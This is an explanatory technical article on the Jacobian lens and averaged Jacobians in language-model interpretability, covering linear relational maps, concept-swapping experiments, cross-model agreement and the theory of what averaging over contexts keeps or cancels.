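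However, they trained their decoders on correct answers and did not average Jacobians. Some of the overlap is also harmless, since a map that finds the gender associated with an occupation ought to work for degrees. Rohweder and colleagues made a stricter test with real LREs. They kept the constant of one relation and replaced its slope with that of another relation with the same subjects. For the country relations, they used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The table gives the number of correct answers at β = 3:

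| Relation | Subjects | Own slope | Other relation's slope | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the slope for largest cities with the constant for capitals yields as many capitals as the original map. Much of the difference between these relations is therefore in the constant, and the mean Jacobian mainly carries information specific to the subject. The slopes are not fully interchangeable, because one from prompts about currencies yields only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. These are small samples of closely related questions. Word forms behave differently, since W alone is nearly enough for them.

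Models' answers about invented subjects are indirect evidence that linear relations supply an answer of the right category. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models about entities that don't exist, such as the star Bolo-03459, which one answer placed in Scorpius. Across 15 relations, models made up an answer more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. When the subjects were real, wrong answers were also more often of the right type for more linear relations. Lu and colleagues fitted their linear maps by regression and have not shown that a linear mechanism produces the answers.

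The prompts seem to matter more than the facts in them, since Merullo and colleagues found that examples the model answers incorrectly work just as well for estimating the map. A mean Jacobian can be a good map for an operation that all its prompts share, at least when the model carries out that operation almost linearly. But whoever selects eight prompts about capitals supplies the concept "capital", which could not have been discovered by the calculation itself. If half of the prompts asked for currencies instead, W and b would each be halfway between their values for the two relations, and the resulting map might not name either the capital or the currency. The Jacobian lens averages over general text that nobody has sorted by relation.

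## The Jacobian lens: one averaged map per layer

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic averaged a language model's Jacobians over general text and used the result to read words off its intermediate layers. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares their findings with a theory of conscious access in the brain, without taking a position on whether the model has experiences. The lens is meant to find verbalisable information, which *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines as what a model does not output but could if asked. For example, a model that correctly gives the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs" has probably worked out "spider" without writing it.

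### Building and reading the lens

Building the lens requires only the model and some general text, with no labels:

1. Run the model on a text and record the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose a layer, a source position t, and a target position t′ that is either t or later. Compute the Jacobian of the final-layer state at t′ with respect to the chosen layer's state at t.
3. Average these matrices over source positions, target positions and texts. Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 texts by default. The result is one mean Jacobian J̄ for each layer.
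4. To read an activation h from that layer, multiply it by J̄ and apply the model's own final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄h)).

The lens's reading is the set of tokens with the highest values. An older method, the logit lens, uses the same formula with the identity matrix in place of J̄. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses in the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B on the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26.

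*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that J̄ has no position index, so the same matrix is applied at every position in a text. Papers define the average slightly differently. *Silent Alarm* (2026) takes the mean over texts, sources and targets together, while Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, sum over targets and then average over sources and texts. If all texts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the two matrices differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. In both cases, early positions count more than late ones because they have more targets. Pairs with large Jacobians also count more, which is why Yan and colleagues measure the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair.

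Summing over target positions reduces the computation. One backward pass from a single coordinate of the final state, summed over all positions, gives one row of the summed Jacobian for every source position. The gradient at position t contains only the effects on t and later positions, because a token can't affect earlier ones. Each text needs as many passes as the residual stream has dimensions.

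### Why Gurnee and colleagues average

The Jacobian for one text reflects both how the model generally uses a direction and what matters in that text. If a multiple-choice question lists France as option B, a push towards "France" may make the model more likely to say "B", but the same push won't do so in a text about gardening. Averaged over many unrelated texts, the effect on "B" should be close to zero, while any general effect on "France" should remain. *U-Space* (2026) describes the result as the model's general disposition to verbalise a word, rather than the word's role in a particular prompt.

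*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains comments on the paper that Anthropic invited from outside experts. In it, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the averaging the conceptual heart of the method. Averaging over prompts about capitals, as Hernandez and colleagues did, keeps whatever those prompts have in common, including the question. General text has no common question, so one might hope that averaging over it leaves only the link between a concept and its word.

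### What a J-lens direction is

Let w_c be the row of the unembedding matrix for token c, including the fixed weights of the final normalisation. Before the normalisation rescales it, the token's score is the dot product of w_c with the final state. In a single context x, a small push δ at the chosen layer changes this score by w_cᵀJ(x)δ to first order. Averaging over contexts gives

E[w_cᵀJ(x)δ] = w_cᵀJ̄δ = d_c·δ, where d_c = J̄ᵀw_c.

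Each token c in the vocabulary has a J-lens direction, d_c. For a push δ of fixed length, d_c·δ is largest when δ points along d_c. So d_c/‖d_c‖ is the unit step that most raises the token's score, to first order and on average over the reference distribution. The score covers the current position and all later ones. Murphy and Brostow show that the same direction is best for a push applied at every position of a text at once, because the effects on each target add up.

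This result holds even when the local Jacobians disagree. Suppose the gradient of a token's score is (1, 3) in half of all contexts and (1, −3) in the other half. The J-lens direction is then (1, 0), and a unit step along it raises the score by 1 in every context. The best unit step in each context would raise it by √10, about 3.2, but the second coordinate, which has the larger effect on the score, cancels in the average. In other cases, the local gradients point in opposite directions, so a step along d_c lowers the score in some contexts even though it raises the average.

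A higher score also doesn't guarantee a higher probability. A token's probability depends on how its score compares with the other tokens' scores, so a change that raises every score equally doesn't affect it. Murphy and Brostow subtract the mean direction over their list of words before comparing models, which removes a component of this kind.

The derivation also doesn't cover large steps, but there is some evidence about them. Murphy and Brostow pushed 19 language models along the J-lens directions of 300 words, halfway through the network and at nearly all positions of 16 new passages. Each push was as long as a typical activation. In 18 of the models, the chosen word then ranked first among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of the words. In Qwen3-8B, this happened for only 52 per cent of the words, but for 98.7 per cent when the push was made at a later layer. The changes in the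 other words' probabilities had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the first-order prediction, after correction for overall differences between words.

The directions therefore often work far beyond the range in which a linear approximation is guaranteed to hold. But these scores pool the passages, so we can't use them to see how much the effect varies with context. Making a model say "spider" is also easier than making it reason as if the animal were a spider, so we need other tests for the reasoning.

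### The J-space

A vocabulary typically has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The J-lens directions may therefore span the whole activation space, in which case one can write any activation as a combination of them in infinitely many ways. To get a more informative description, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time and only positive amounts. An activation lies in the J-space if

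h = a₁d_{c₁} + … + a_k d_{c_k}, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and k at most about 25.

For a small picture of this, take a plane with three token directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and set k to 1. The span of the directions is the whole plane, but the J-space consists of just three rays from the origin. With larger k, the rays become cones. The J-space is not a linear subspace, because the sum of two of its members may need more than k directions, and the negative of a member may need negative amounts. Most activations lie outside it, so Gurnee and colleagues look for the nearest point in the J-space and treat the remainder separately. An approximate algorithm finds this point. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses one such algorithm, gradient pursuit, to describe a steering direction by a few tokens. (Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" more loosely for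 the whole set of J-lens directions and the angles between them.)

The J-space is therefore quite different from the span of the top singular vectors of J̄, which is a linear subspace. If J̄ has singular values σᵢ, output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ, then

d_c = σ₁(u₁·w_c)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·w_c)v₂ + …

Each J-lens direction is a weighted sum of the input singular vectors of J̄, with more weight on those with larger singular values. Unlike the singular vectors, which are perpendicular, J-lens directions can overlap. They also have a definite sign, because raising a token's score is different from lowering it, while the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Each J-lens direction is labeled by its token, but a singular vector may affect hundreds of tokens, and we would have to guess what it means.

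Gurnee and colleagues arrived at the limit of about 25 by adding J-lens directions to the description of an activation until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The median number plateaued at about that level in the middle layers. Many of these directions are near-synonyms or different aspects of one thing. Dehaene and colleagues mention a later analysis that found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

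These 25 directions account for at most about 10 per cent of the variance of activations beyond what random directions would explain, so the J-lens provides at best a partial concept basis. *J-Space* suggests that much of the remaining variance concerns syntax and the bookkeeping of individual tokens. A small share is not in itself a defect. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, because the lens measures the effect of perturbing activations, not how much they vary.

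The part inside the J-space also seems to matter more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for concepts that the model uses to reach an answer, and split each probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance but accounted for most of the probe's ability to change the answer.

### Swapping concepts

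A global direction for a concept should work whatever the model is doing with that concept. Gurnee and colleagues test this by exchanging two concepts inside the model and checking whether later computations follow. Let a and b be the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and write the activation as

h = αa + βb + r,

where r is perpendicular to both. The swap replaces h with βa + αb + r, which is the same as adding (α − β)(b − a). One can't find α and β by taking dot products, since a and b generally overlap. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1, 0) contains no b at all, but its dot product with b is 0.6. The pseudoinverse of the matrix with columns a and b solves for both amounts together and gives the correct values, 1 and 0.

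Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8 legs to 6. In another example, the lens showed "fight" as Claude continued a poem after the line "The soldier marched into the night". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the direction did more than promote its own token.

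The best way to test whether a direction is global is to make the same swap in prompts that ask different questions. When France was swapped for China, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia to prompts asking for the capital, the language and the continent. But Gurnee and colleagues got the right answer for the new concept in only 76 of all 192 trials, or 40 per cent.

Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101, or 53 per cent. If α is 5 and β is 1, a shift of twice the length leaves −3 of the old concept and 9 of the new one, amounts that are unlikely to occur naturally. Doubling may help because the averaged direction captures only part of the concept, so a normal swap leaves some of the old concept in place. The change in the answer may also be S-shaped, so that a small shift has little effect. Hernandez and colleagues also needed larger edits than their averaged slopes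 implied. The successful swaps are good evidence that several computations can use the same direction, but nearly half of the trials failed even at double strength, so a named direction for a concept need not control every use of it.

The same swap can also change one use of a concept in a text but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must therefore represent the language in at least one other way that the J-lens direction doesn't capture. Removing the active J-lens directions also affected some abilities much more than others. Accuracy on a task that needs several steps of reasoning fell almost to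 zero, while many routine predictions stayed the same, although stronger removal also made the text less coherent.

Some successful swaps could have a simpler explanation. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and contributed to the commentary, points out that the directions for France and Paris may be similar, so changing "France" would also change "Paris" directly, without any intermediate reasoning. If this were the whole explanation, swapping the answer should work at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked considerably better, and Nanda finds this persuasive.

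### Layers, targets and number of texts

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues locate the useful range at 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. The noise could mean that the local Jacobians differ too much for their average to be useful, since more nonlinear layers lie between an early layer and the output. It could also mean that the model has not yet formed any concept it could put into words. The readings alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

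Most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' quantitative tests comes from including later target positions. They also tried a version that averages only the effect of each position on its own final state, and Nanda reports that it did only slightly better than the logit lens in those tests. He adds that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, this version still gives better readings than the logit lens in somewhat earlier layers, but their tests don't capture this.

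Nanda's example of Michael Jordan suggests why. At the word "Jordan", a model looks up many facts about him, including basketball, before it is clear which will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later. A Jacobian to a later position includes this later effect, which a Jacobian to the same position mostly misses. The identity path of the residual stream can't explain the improvement, because it stays within one position and any effect on a later token has to pass through attention. The variant with frozen attention patterns keeps only the part of these effects that travels through the values.

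The number of texts matters less. *J-Space* reports that about 100 are enough for a usable lens and that going up to 1,000 brings modest improvements. Nanda reads the paper's tests as showing that ten texts are almost as good as 1,000 and that even one is "pretty respectable". One reason is that a single text contains many Jacobians. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of a source position and a target position that is the same or later. These pairs are far from independent because they come from one document, but they involve different words and distances. The success with so few texts is also some evidence that much of what the lens uses recurs from one context to the next. But a few successful lenses don't establish that any text will do.

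The lens also did better than a tuned lens, which uses regression to predict the final state from an intermediate one. *J-Space* reports that the tuned lens can skip the unspoken intermediate steps. Nanda's explanation is that regression picks up everything that usually accompanies a concept, while a Jacobian measures only what a small increase in the concept would cause. By Stein's identity, the regression matrix would equal the average Jacobian for Gaussian inputs if the regression used all the inputs, but the tuned lens uses only the activation at one position. The final state also depends on activations at earlier positions, which are correlated with this one, so the regression matrix includes some of their effects.

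### Replication on an open model

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts of 128 tokens. They skipped the first four tokens of each text, whose activations are unusually large, and took the penultimate layer as the target. Some results held up and others did not:

- Swapping the concept that the model was about to report had a weak but positive effect.
- Telling the model to think about something while it did another task had moderate success in making the concept appear in the lens.
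- Tests on multilingual concepts and misspelt words replicated.
- On questions that need two facts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.
- Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed.

Nanda suggests that his two-fact questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are linearly related. He attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible experimental mistakes or to Qwen being weaker than Claude. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that the evidence for intermediate reasoning steps, the most impressive part of the original work, comes mainly from Anthropic's own models. The same group also built a lens for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, using four texts and about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and it seemed to work reasonably well.

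They also noticed that after ambiguous sentences, such as puns or lines of verse without context, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence", which the original paper had not reported. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But removing the directions had little effect, and Nanda regards the finding as preliminary. He suspects that English-centred models have similar concepts but no single token for them. Many models split numbers into digits, for example, so the J-lens has no direction for "twenty-two" even if the model does. The concepts the lens can find therefore depend partly on the tokeniser.

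Nanda concludes that models store intermediate concepts in directions that many computations share, and that the J-lens is a useful but noisy approximation of them. He expects the errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and pushing harder along it also amplifies the error. He would use the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them.

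### Agreement between models

J-lens directions have similar arrangements in different language models, especially in late layers, which suggests that they are not mostly an accident of one network. Murphy and Brostow computed lenses for 23 models from five families, using passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every pair of words in a set of 1,456, they calculated the cosine between the two words' J-lens directions, then compared these cosines across models. The similarity between models from different families was 0.50 at the first block and 0.78 in late layers, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score about 0 and proportional ones score 1.

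Some of this agreement comes from the unembedding matrices, which score 0.64 without any Jacobian. With trained unembeddings and random weights in all the blocks, the score in late layers was 0.57, so the trained layers do add to the agreement. Removing the influence of word co-occurrence statistics lowered the score only from 0.78 to 0.72.

Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between the directions of two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. At mid-depth, steering with the rotated direction made the intended word the top candidate 95.5 per cent of the time, against 98.2 per cent for the receiving model's own direction. The two directions' side effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.78, which rose to 0.85 when the best linear map replaced the rotation. Rotations from language models to image classifiers that had not been trained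 on text also worked, but their effect was only 23 per cent as large as that of the classifier's own directions.

The angles behind these comparisons depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gradient of a token's score is (1, 1), and we multiply the first coordinate of the activation by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10. The network computes the same function, but the gradient is now (0.1, 1). A step in that direction corresponds to (0.01, 1) in the old coordinates, so the direction of steepest increase has changed. Only the product d_c·δ, the effect of a given push δ, stays the same.

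Murphy and Brostow reply that normalisation rules out most such changes. RMSNorm divides an activation by its length, and stretching one coordinate changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, which no linear layer can undo. They prove that later weights can exactly compensate for a change of coordinates only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling, so angles between J-lens directions are well defined within each model. The proof doesn't explain why two separately trained models should differ by roughly a rotation. Murphy and Brostow only conjecture that this happens because both have learned the same relations between concepts.

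They also use a comparison that doesn't depend on coordinates. For two words s and t, they compute d_sᵀΣd_t, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the covariance between the readings d_s·h and d_t·h, which stay the same under any change of coordinates. With this measure, agreement in late layers rose to 0.91, compared with 0.58 when the identity replaced the Jacobians, so the agreement is not an artefact of the coordinates.

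Still, two models' averages can agree even when the Jacobians within each model differ across contexts. For example, two networks that both compute x₁² have the same mean gradient over the same inputs, but that mean combines opposite effects of x₁ within each network.

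## What averaging over contexts keeps and what it cancels

The J-lens applies the same mean Jacobian J̄ in every context, although the local Jacobians differ. Two papers try to explain what J̄ retains of them. In August 2026, Yan and colleagues argued that J̄ is close to the best linear predictor of the model's later states. In October 2026, Ostrow and colleagues objected that this argument depends on an unrealistic assumption about activations. They argued that averaging keeps directions whose effect is strong and consistent across contexts.

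### The mean Jacobian as a regression

Let h be an activation at the chosen layer, with covariance Σ, and let f(h) be the average of the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. If h is Gaussian, then by Stein's identity the average Jacobian J̄ equals the least-squares slope W* = Cov(f(h), h)Σ⁻¹. J̄h would then be the best linear prediction of f(h), up to an additive constant, which would explain why it decodes into sensible words.

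Yan and colleagues identify two errors in this guess. The first is the curvature error, which remains even with the best possible slope:

ε² = E‖f(h) − E[f(h)] − W*(h − μ)‖².

The second is the slope gap D = W* − J̄, which is zero for Gaussian activations. Its size is at most √(E‖f(h) − E[f(h)]‖²) · √(E‖r(h)‖²), where r(h) is the difference between the true score of the density and the Gaussian formula, so the gap is small if the activations are nearly Gaussian or the output hardly varies.

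In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the chosen layer approaches the final one. Yan and colleagues take this as the reason the J-lens gives mostly noise in early layers. This is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence for it. Near the output, few blocks remain and the Jacobian approaches the identity, so we would expect a linear map to do better there under almost any explanation.

### Adding the two errors

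For the total squared error of J̄, Yan and colleagues add the curvature error to the sum of the squared entries of D, which gives ε² + ‖D‖². This formula omits the covariance of the activations. To derive the correct one, let e be the error of the least-squares prediction. Then

f(h) − E[f(h)] − J̄(h − μ) = e + D(h − μ).

Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with h, so the cross term vanishes when we square and average:

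E‖f(h) − E[f(h)] − J̄(h − μ)‖² = ε² + tr(DΣDᵀ).

The two formulas agree if Σ is the identity matrix, but the derivation by Yan and colleagues assumes only that Σ is invertible.

In the earlier example of x³ with a logistic distribution of variance 1, the least-squares slope is 4.2 and the mean derivative is 3. The curvature error is about 22.2 and the slope gap adds 1.2² = 1.44, for a total of about 23.7. If we record the same activation on a scale ten times as large, so that h = 10x, the slopes become 0.42 and 0.3, but the predictions and their errors stay the same. The correct formula still adds 0.12² · 100 = 1.44, while the formula that omits the variance adds only 0.0144.

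Yan and colleagues report that the measured error of the J-lens agrees with their theory. This agreement may not reveal the missing factor, because in the example the curvature error dominates and their formula would be only about 6 per cent too low. The omission matters more for a coordinate with a large spread. If its standard deviation is 100, a slope gap of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to their sum but 1 to the actual error.

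Even for perfectly Gaussian activations, a regression on one position also picks up the effects of correlated activations at other positions, as the tuned lens does. If the final states are a function F(h, z), where z holds the other activations in the same layer, and h and z are jointly Gaussian, then

W* = E[∂F/∂h] + E[∂F/∂z] Cov(z, h) Σ⁻¹.

The mean Jacobian J̄ is only the first term of the least-squares slope. Suppose the model ignores h and copies z, where h and z are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The mean Jacobian with respect to h is 0, but the least-squares slope of the output on h is 0.9 because h is correlated with z.

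If the J-lens worked because it approximates a regression, then fitting the regression directly should work at least as well. The tuned lens is fitted directly, but it tends to miss unspoken intermediate steps. This is also evidence against the regression account, though not decisive, because the tuned lens predicts the final state at only one position.

### Activations far from Gaussian

Ostrow and colleagues point out that transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found outliers with absolute values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance.

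These large values typically occur in a fixed coordinate at the first token of a text, so the coordinate is moderate at most tokens and enormous at a few. A Gaussian fits this pattern poorly, although it could account for large values alone because it can have any variance. The outliers are also hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters that were given a separate, protected channel for the information they use to predict the next token. The models developed the same outlier inside the new channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger.

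To see the effect of such an outlier, suppose a coordinate x lies between −½ and ½ at 99 per cent of tokens and equals 1,000 at the rest, and let f(x) be the smaller of x and 10. The mean derivative is 0.99, but the least-squares slope is about 0.01 because the fitted line mostly connects the ordinary tokens to the extreme ones. The mean derivative better describes how a small change in x affects f at an ordinary token, so non-Gaussian activations are a bigger problem for the regression account than for the J-lens itself.

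Leaving out the first few tokens, as Nanda and his collaborators did for Qwen 3.6 27B, can reduce the problem, but the remaining activations may not be Gaussian either. The objection doesn't refute everything in the earlier paper. Yan and colleagues include the non-Gaussian gap in their theory, and they describe the work as in progress.

### Magnitude times coherence

Ostrow and colleagues ask instead what makes J̄ respond strongly to a direction. Let c be a context, meaning a text and a position in it, and let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from that position to the final state τ tokens later. They first average K over lags τ from 1 to H, which gives a matrix G_c for each context, and then average G_c over contexts to get J̄. (They leave out lag 0, the effect on the same position.) For a unit vector v, they define three numbers:

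- the response magnitude a = E‖K(c, τ)v‖, the average length of the response over all contexts and lags;
- the lag coherence ρ_τ = E‖G_c v‖ / a;
- the context coherence ρ_c = ‖J̄v‖ / E‖G_c v‖.

When we multiply the three, the numerators and denominators cancel and leave

‖J̄v‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c.

A mean of vectors is never longer than their mean length, so each coherence lies between 0 and 1. Context coherence is 1 only if all the nonzero responses G_c v point in the same direction.

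Suppose the output is a single number and there are two contexts and two lags. In the first context, a push along v changes the output by 5 at lag one and by 1 at lag two. In the second, it changes the output by 1 at lag one and by −3 at lag two. The average length of these four changes is 2.5. Averaging over lags gives 3 for the first context and −1 for the second, with an average length of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Averaging 3 and −1 gives 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. The product, 2.5 · 0.8 · 0.5, is 1, which equals the length of the average of all four changes.

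If we average over contexts first, the lags give 3 and −1, and the two coherences swap values. Ostrow and colleagues note that the split depends on the order of averaging. The product of the two coherences is therefore more meaningful than either one alone.

The factorisation requires no assumption about the network or the distribution of activations. It implies that the leading input singular vector of J̄ is the unit vector with the largest product a · ρ_τ · ρ_c, and that each later one has the largest product among the unit vectors perpendicular to those before it. A direction can therefore rank highly because it is coherent or because it is strong.

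The second-moment matrix helps to separate the two. Since the average length a is at most the root mean square length,

ρ_τ · ρ_c ≥ ‖J̄v‖ / √(E‖K(c, τ)v‖²).

The right-hand side requires only J̄ and the second-moment matrix of the same Jacobians, so one can use it to certify that a direction is coherent.

For Gaussian activations, coherence and regression are related. With Σ equal to the identity, the Poincaré inequality gives

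E‖f(h) − E[f(h)] − J̄(h − μ)‖² ≤ E‖J(h) − J̄‖²,

where the norm on the right is again the sum of squared entries. If the local Jacobians agree, J̄ must also be a good predictor. The converse is false. The derivative of x + 0.01 sin(100x) swings between 0 and 2, yet the function never differs from x by more than 0.01.

### Flattening and cancellation

Averaging can go wrong in two ways. In the first, the matrices have the same singular directions but differ in how strong each one is. Suppose the Jacobian is diagonal with entries (1, 0.1) in half of all contexts and (0.1, 1) in the other half. In every context, one direction is ten times as strong as the other. The mean has entries (0.55, 0.55), so its singular values are equal and its singular vectors are arbitrary.

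Context coherence doesn't detect this problem. A push along the first axis always moves the output along the first axis, by 1 or by 0.1, so its context coherence is exactly 1. A push along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has a larger average response size, about 0.71, but a lower context coherence, about 0.77. Multiplying average response size by context coherence gives 0.55 for both. The second-moment matrix doesn't detect the problem either, because both of its diagonal entries are 0.505. A flat spectrum in J̄ is therefore not evidence that the individual Jacobians lacked strong directions.

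In the second case, the direction of the response changes. If the Jacobian is diagonal with entries (1, 100) in half of all contexts and (1, −100) in the other half, its mean has entries (1, 0). The second direction vanishes from the mean, although its effect is 100 times as strong as that of the first in every context. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text that begins with "today is opposite day", so the model has to process later statements differently.

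Opposite effects cancel completely only if they balance. If the sign is positive in 51 per cent of contexts and negative in 49 per cent, the mean entry is 2. The second direction then has the larger singular value in J̄, even though its context coherence is only 0.02. A large singular value therefore does not guarantee that a direction has a consistent effect.

### When context-specific effects average out

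Ostrow and colleagues also give conditions under which J̄ keeps the effects that are consistent across contexts and discards the others. They treat layers as time and token positions as space, and borrow from Lyapunov theory, the study of how small disturbances grow or shrink in a dynamical system. Each Jacobian is the sum of S(τ), which is the same in every context, and a remainder R(c, τ), which varies with context. In S, a disturbance in the i-th direction grows or shrinks by a fixed factor per layer and is multiplied by exp(μᵢ + iθᵢ) from each token to the next, where μᵢ describes decay and θᵢ rotation.

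Averaging over lags favours directions that change slowly. If θᵢ is 180 degrees, the effect reverses at every token, so successive lags cancel. If the effect neither decays nor rotates much, the average is close to the effect at one lag. Multiplying each Jacobian by exp(−iωτ) before averaging instead favours directions whose effect rotates by ω per token. Ostrow and colleagues suggest using this to find information that changes from word to word, such as syntax, but have tried it only in small models.

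For the remainder, let R_c be its average over lags. If c and c′ are two independently drawn contexts, then

‖E[R_c]v‖² = E⟨R_c v, R_c′ v⟩.

The average remainder is small if its responses to the same push usually point in unrelated directions. From here on, let ‖·‖ of a matrix mean its largest singular value, and let M be that of the shared part after averaging over lags. The bound requires that:

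- the shared part really does use the same perpendicular input directions and the same perpendicular output directions in every context, and its strength doesn't grow from token to token;
- the context-specific part is on average no stronger than the shared part, E‖R_c‖² ≤ M²;
- the average overlap |⟨R_c v, R_c′ v⟩| is at most ηE‖R_c‖² for every unit vector v, with η below 1.

So ‖E[R_c]‖ ≤ √η M. With η = 0.01, the leftover context-specific effects are at most a tenth as strong as the strongest shared direction. With η = 0.25, they can be half as strong. The singular values of the shared part may fall steeply, so effects of that size could be stronger than most of the shared directions.

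These assumptions already assume much of the conclusion. The example with entries of ±100 violates the second one, so the bound doesn't hold for it when the signs don't balance. Nobody has published a value of η for a language model. The factorisation remains valid without a shared part, but then it only describes what J̄ contains and doesn't guarantee that any direction in J̄ is coherent.

### Jacobians sampled from four models

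To see how far the mean is from the Jacobians it averages, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, using eight positions from each of 96 texts. The texts came from 16 datasets, which included Wikipedia in six languages, three kinds of computer code, poems, recipes and contract clauses. Each Jacobian runs from the middle block at one token to the last block at the next token, so the identity path of the residual stream contributes nothing.

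For each matrix, they took the logarithms of the 100 largest singular values and reduced them to two dimensions by principal component analysis. In all four models, the mean Jacobian J̄ lay apart from the individual ones. The subspaces spanned by its leading 100 input and output directions also differed from those of the individual matrices, so J̄ should not be treated as a typical Jacobian.

However, the mean can differ from the individual Jacobians whether averaging has succeeded or failed. Suppose each Jacobian is the sum of one strong shared direction and a large random matrix. Averaging largely cancels the random parts and leaves a mean close to the shared part alone. Its singular values and subspaces are unlike those of any individual matrix, which is what we want. In the flattening example, the mean also differs from the individual matrices, but because it has lost their structure.

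Measuring coherence directly would distinguish these cases, and would require only the lengths of J̄v and of the individual responses, which one can calculate from the same 768 matrices. Ostrow and colleagues report the three factors only for small artificial tasks, and name this as the main limitation of their work.

### Varying one factor at a time

In these tasks, a two-layer transformer learns to predict tokens that depend on three hidden variables, each with a position on a ring. At every step, each variable either moves a fixed number of places around the ring or jumps to a random place. The probability of the fixed move is called the variable's persistence, and some versions add a small random shift to that move. Only about a fifth of the tokens reveal the positions, so predicting well requires keeping track of them in between.

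The optimal predictor, a Bayes filter, has Jacobians that one can write down exactly. A small change in the evidence affects all later beliefs until the next token that reveals the positions, when new evidence overwrites the old. At each step in between, the effect shrinks by a factor proportional to the persistence and rotates by the angle that the variable moves. Ostrow and colleagues could therefore vary one factor of ‖J̄v‖ while keeping the others nearly constant:

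| What differs between the three variables | Settings | Factor affected | Values in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Response magnitude | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Rotation per token | 0°, 90°, 180° | Lag coherence | 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| Mean sign of a key | 1, 0.75, 0 | Context coherence | 1, 0.75, 0 |

In the last experiment, every token has a key of +1 or −1. If the previous token's key is −1, the current token shows the variable's position reversed, and the model has to undo the reversal. When both keys are equally common, the same change in the current token means the variable moved one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half.

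The measured factors for the Bayes filter matched the theory. The singular vectors of J̄ corresponded to the hidden variables, in the predicted order, without any labels. The trained transformers had the same order in every run of the persistence experiment. In the rotation experiment, they had it in every run at the embedding layer and in all but one run between the two blocks.

The last experiment also shows that a concept's absence from J̄ is not evidence that the model ignores it. A variable with a mean key of 0 matters as much for prediction as the others, and the Bayes filter uses it in every context, but its direction is absent from the filter's mean Jacobian.

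The transformers departed most from the theory in this experiment. Their context coherence was much higher than the predicted 0 for the variable with a mean key of 0, and lower than predicted for the other two. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased toward processing information the same way in all contexts. Alternatively, the direction fitted to the variable with a mean key of 0 may also carry other information that has a more consistent effect. Several of the lens's directions matched quantities other than the hidden variables, mainly the keys and whether the current token revealed anything.

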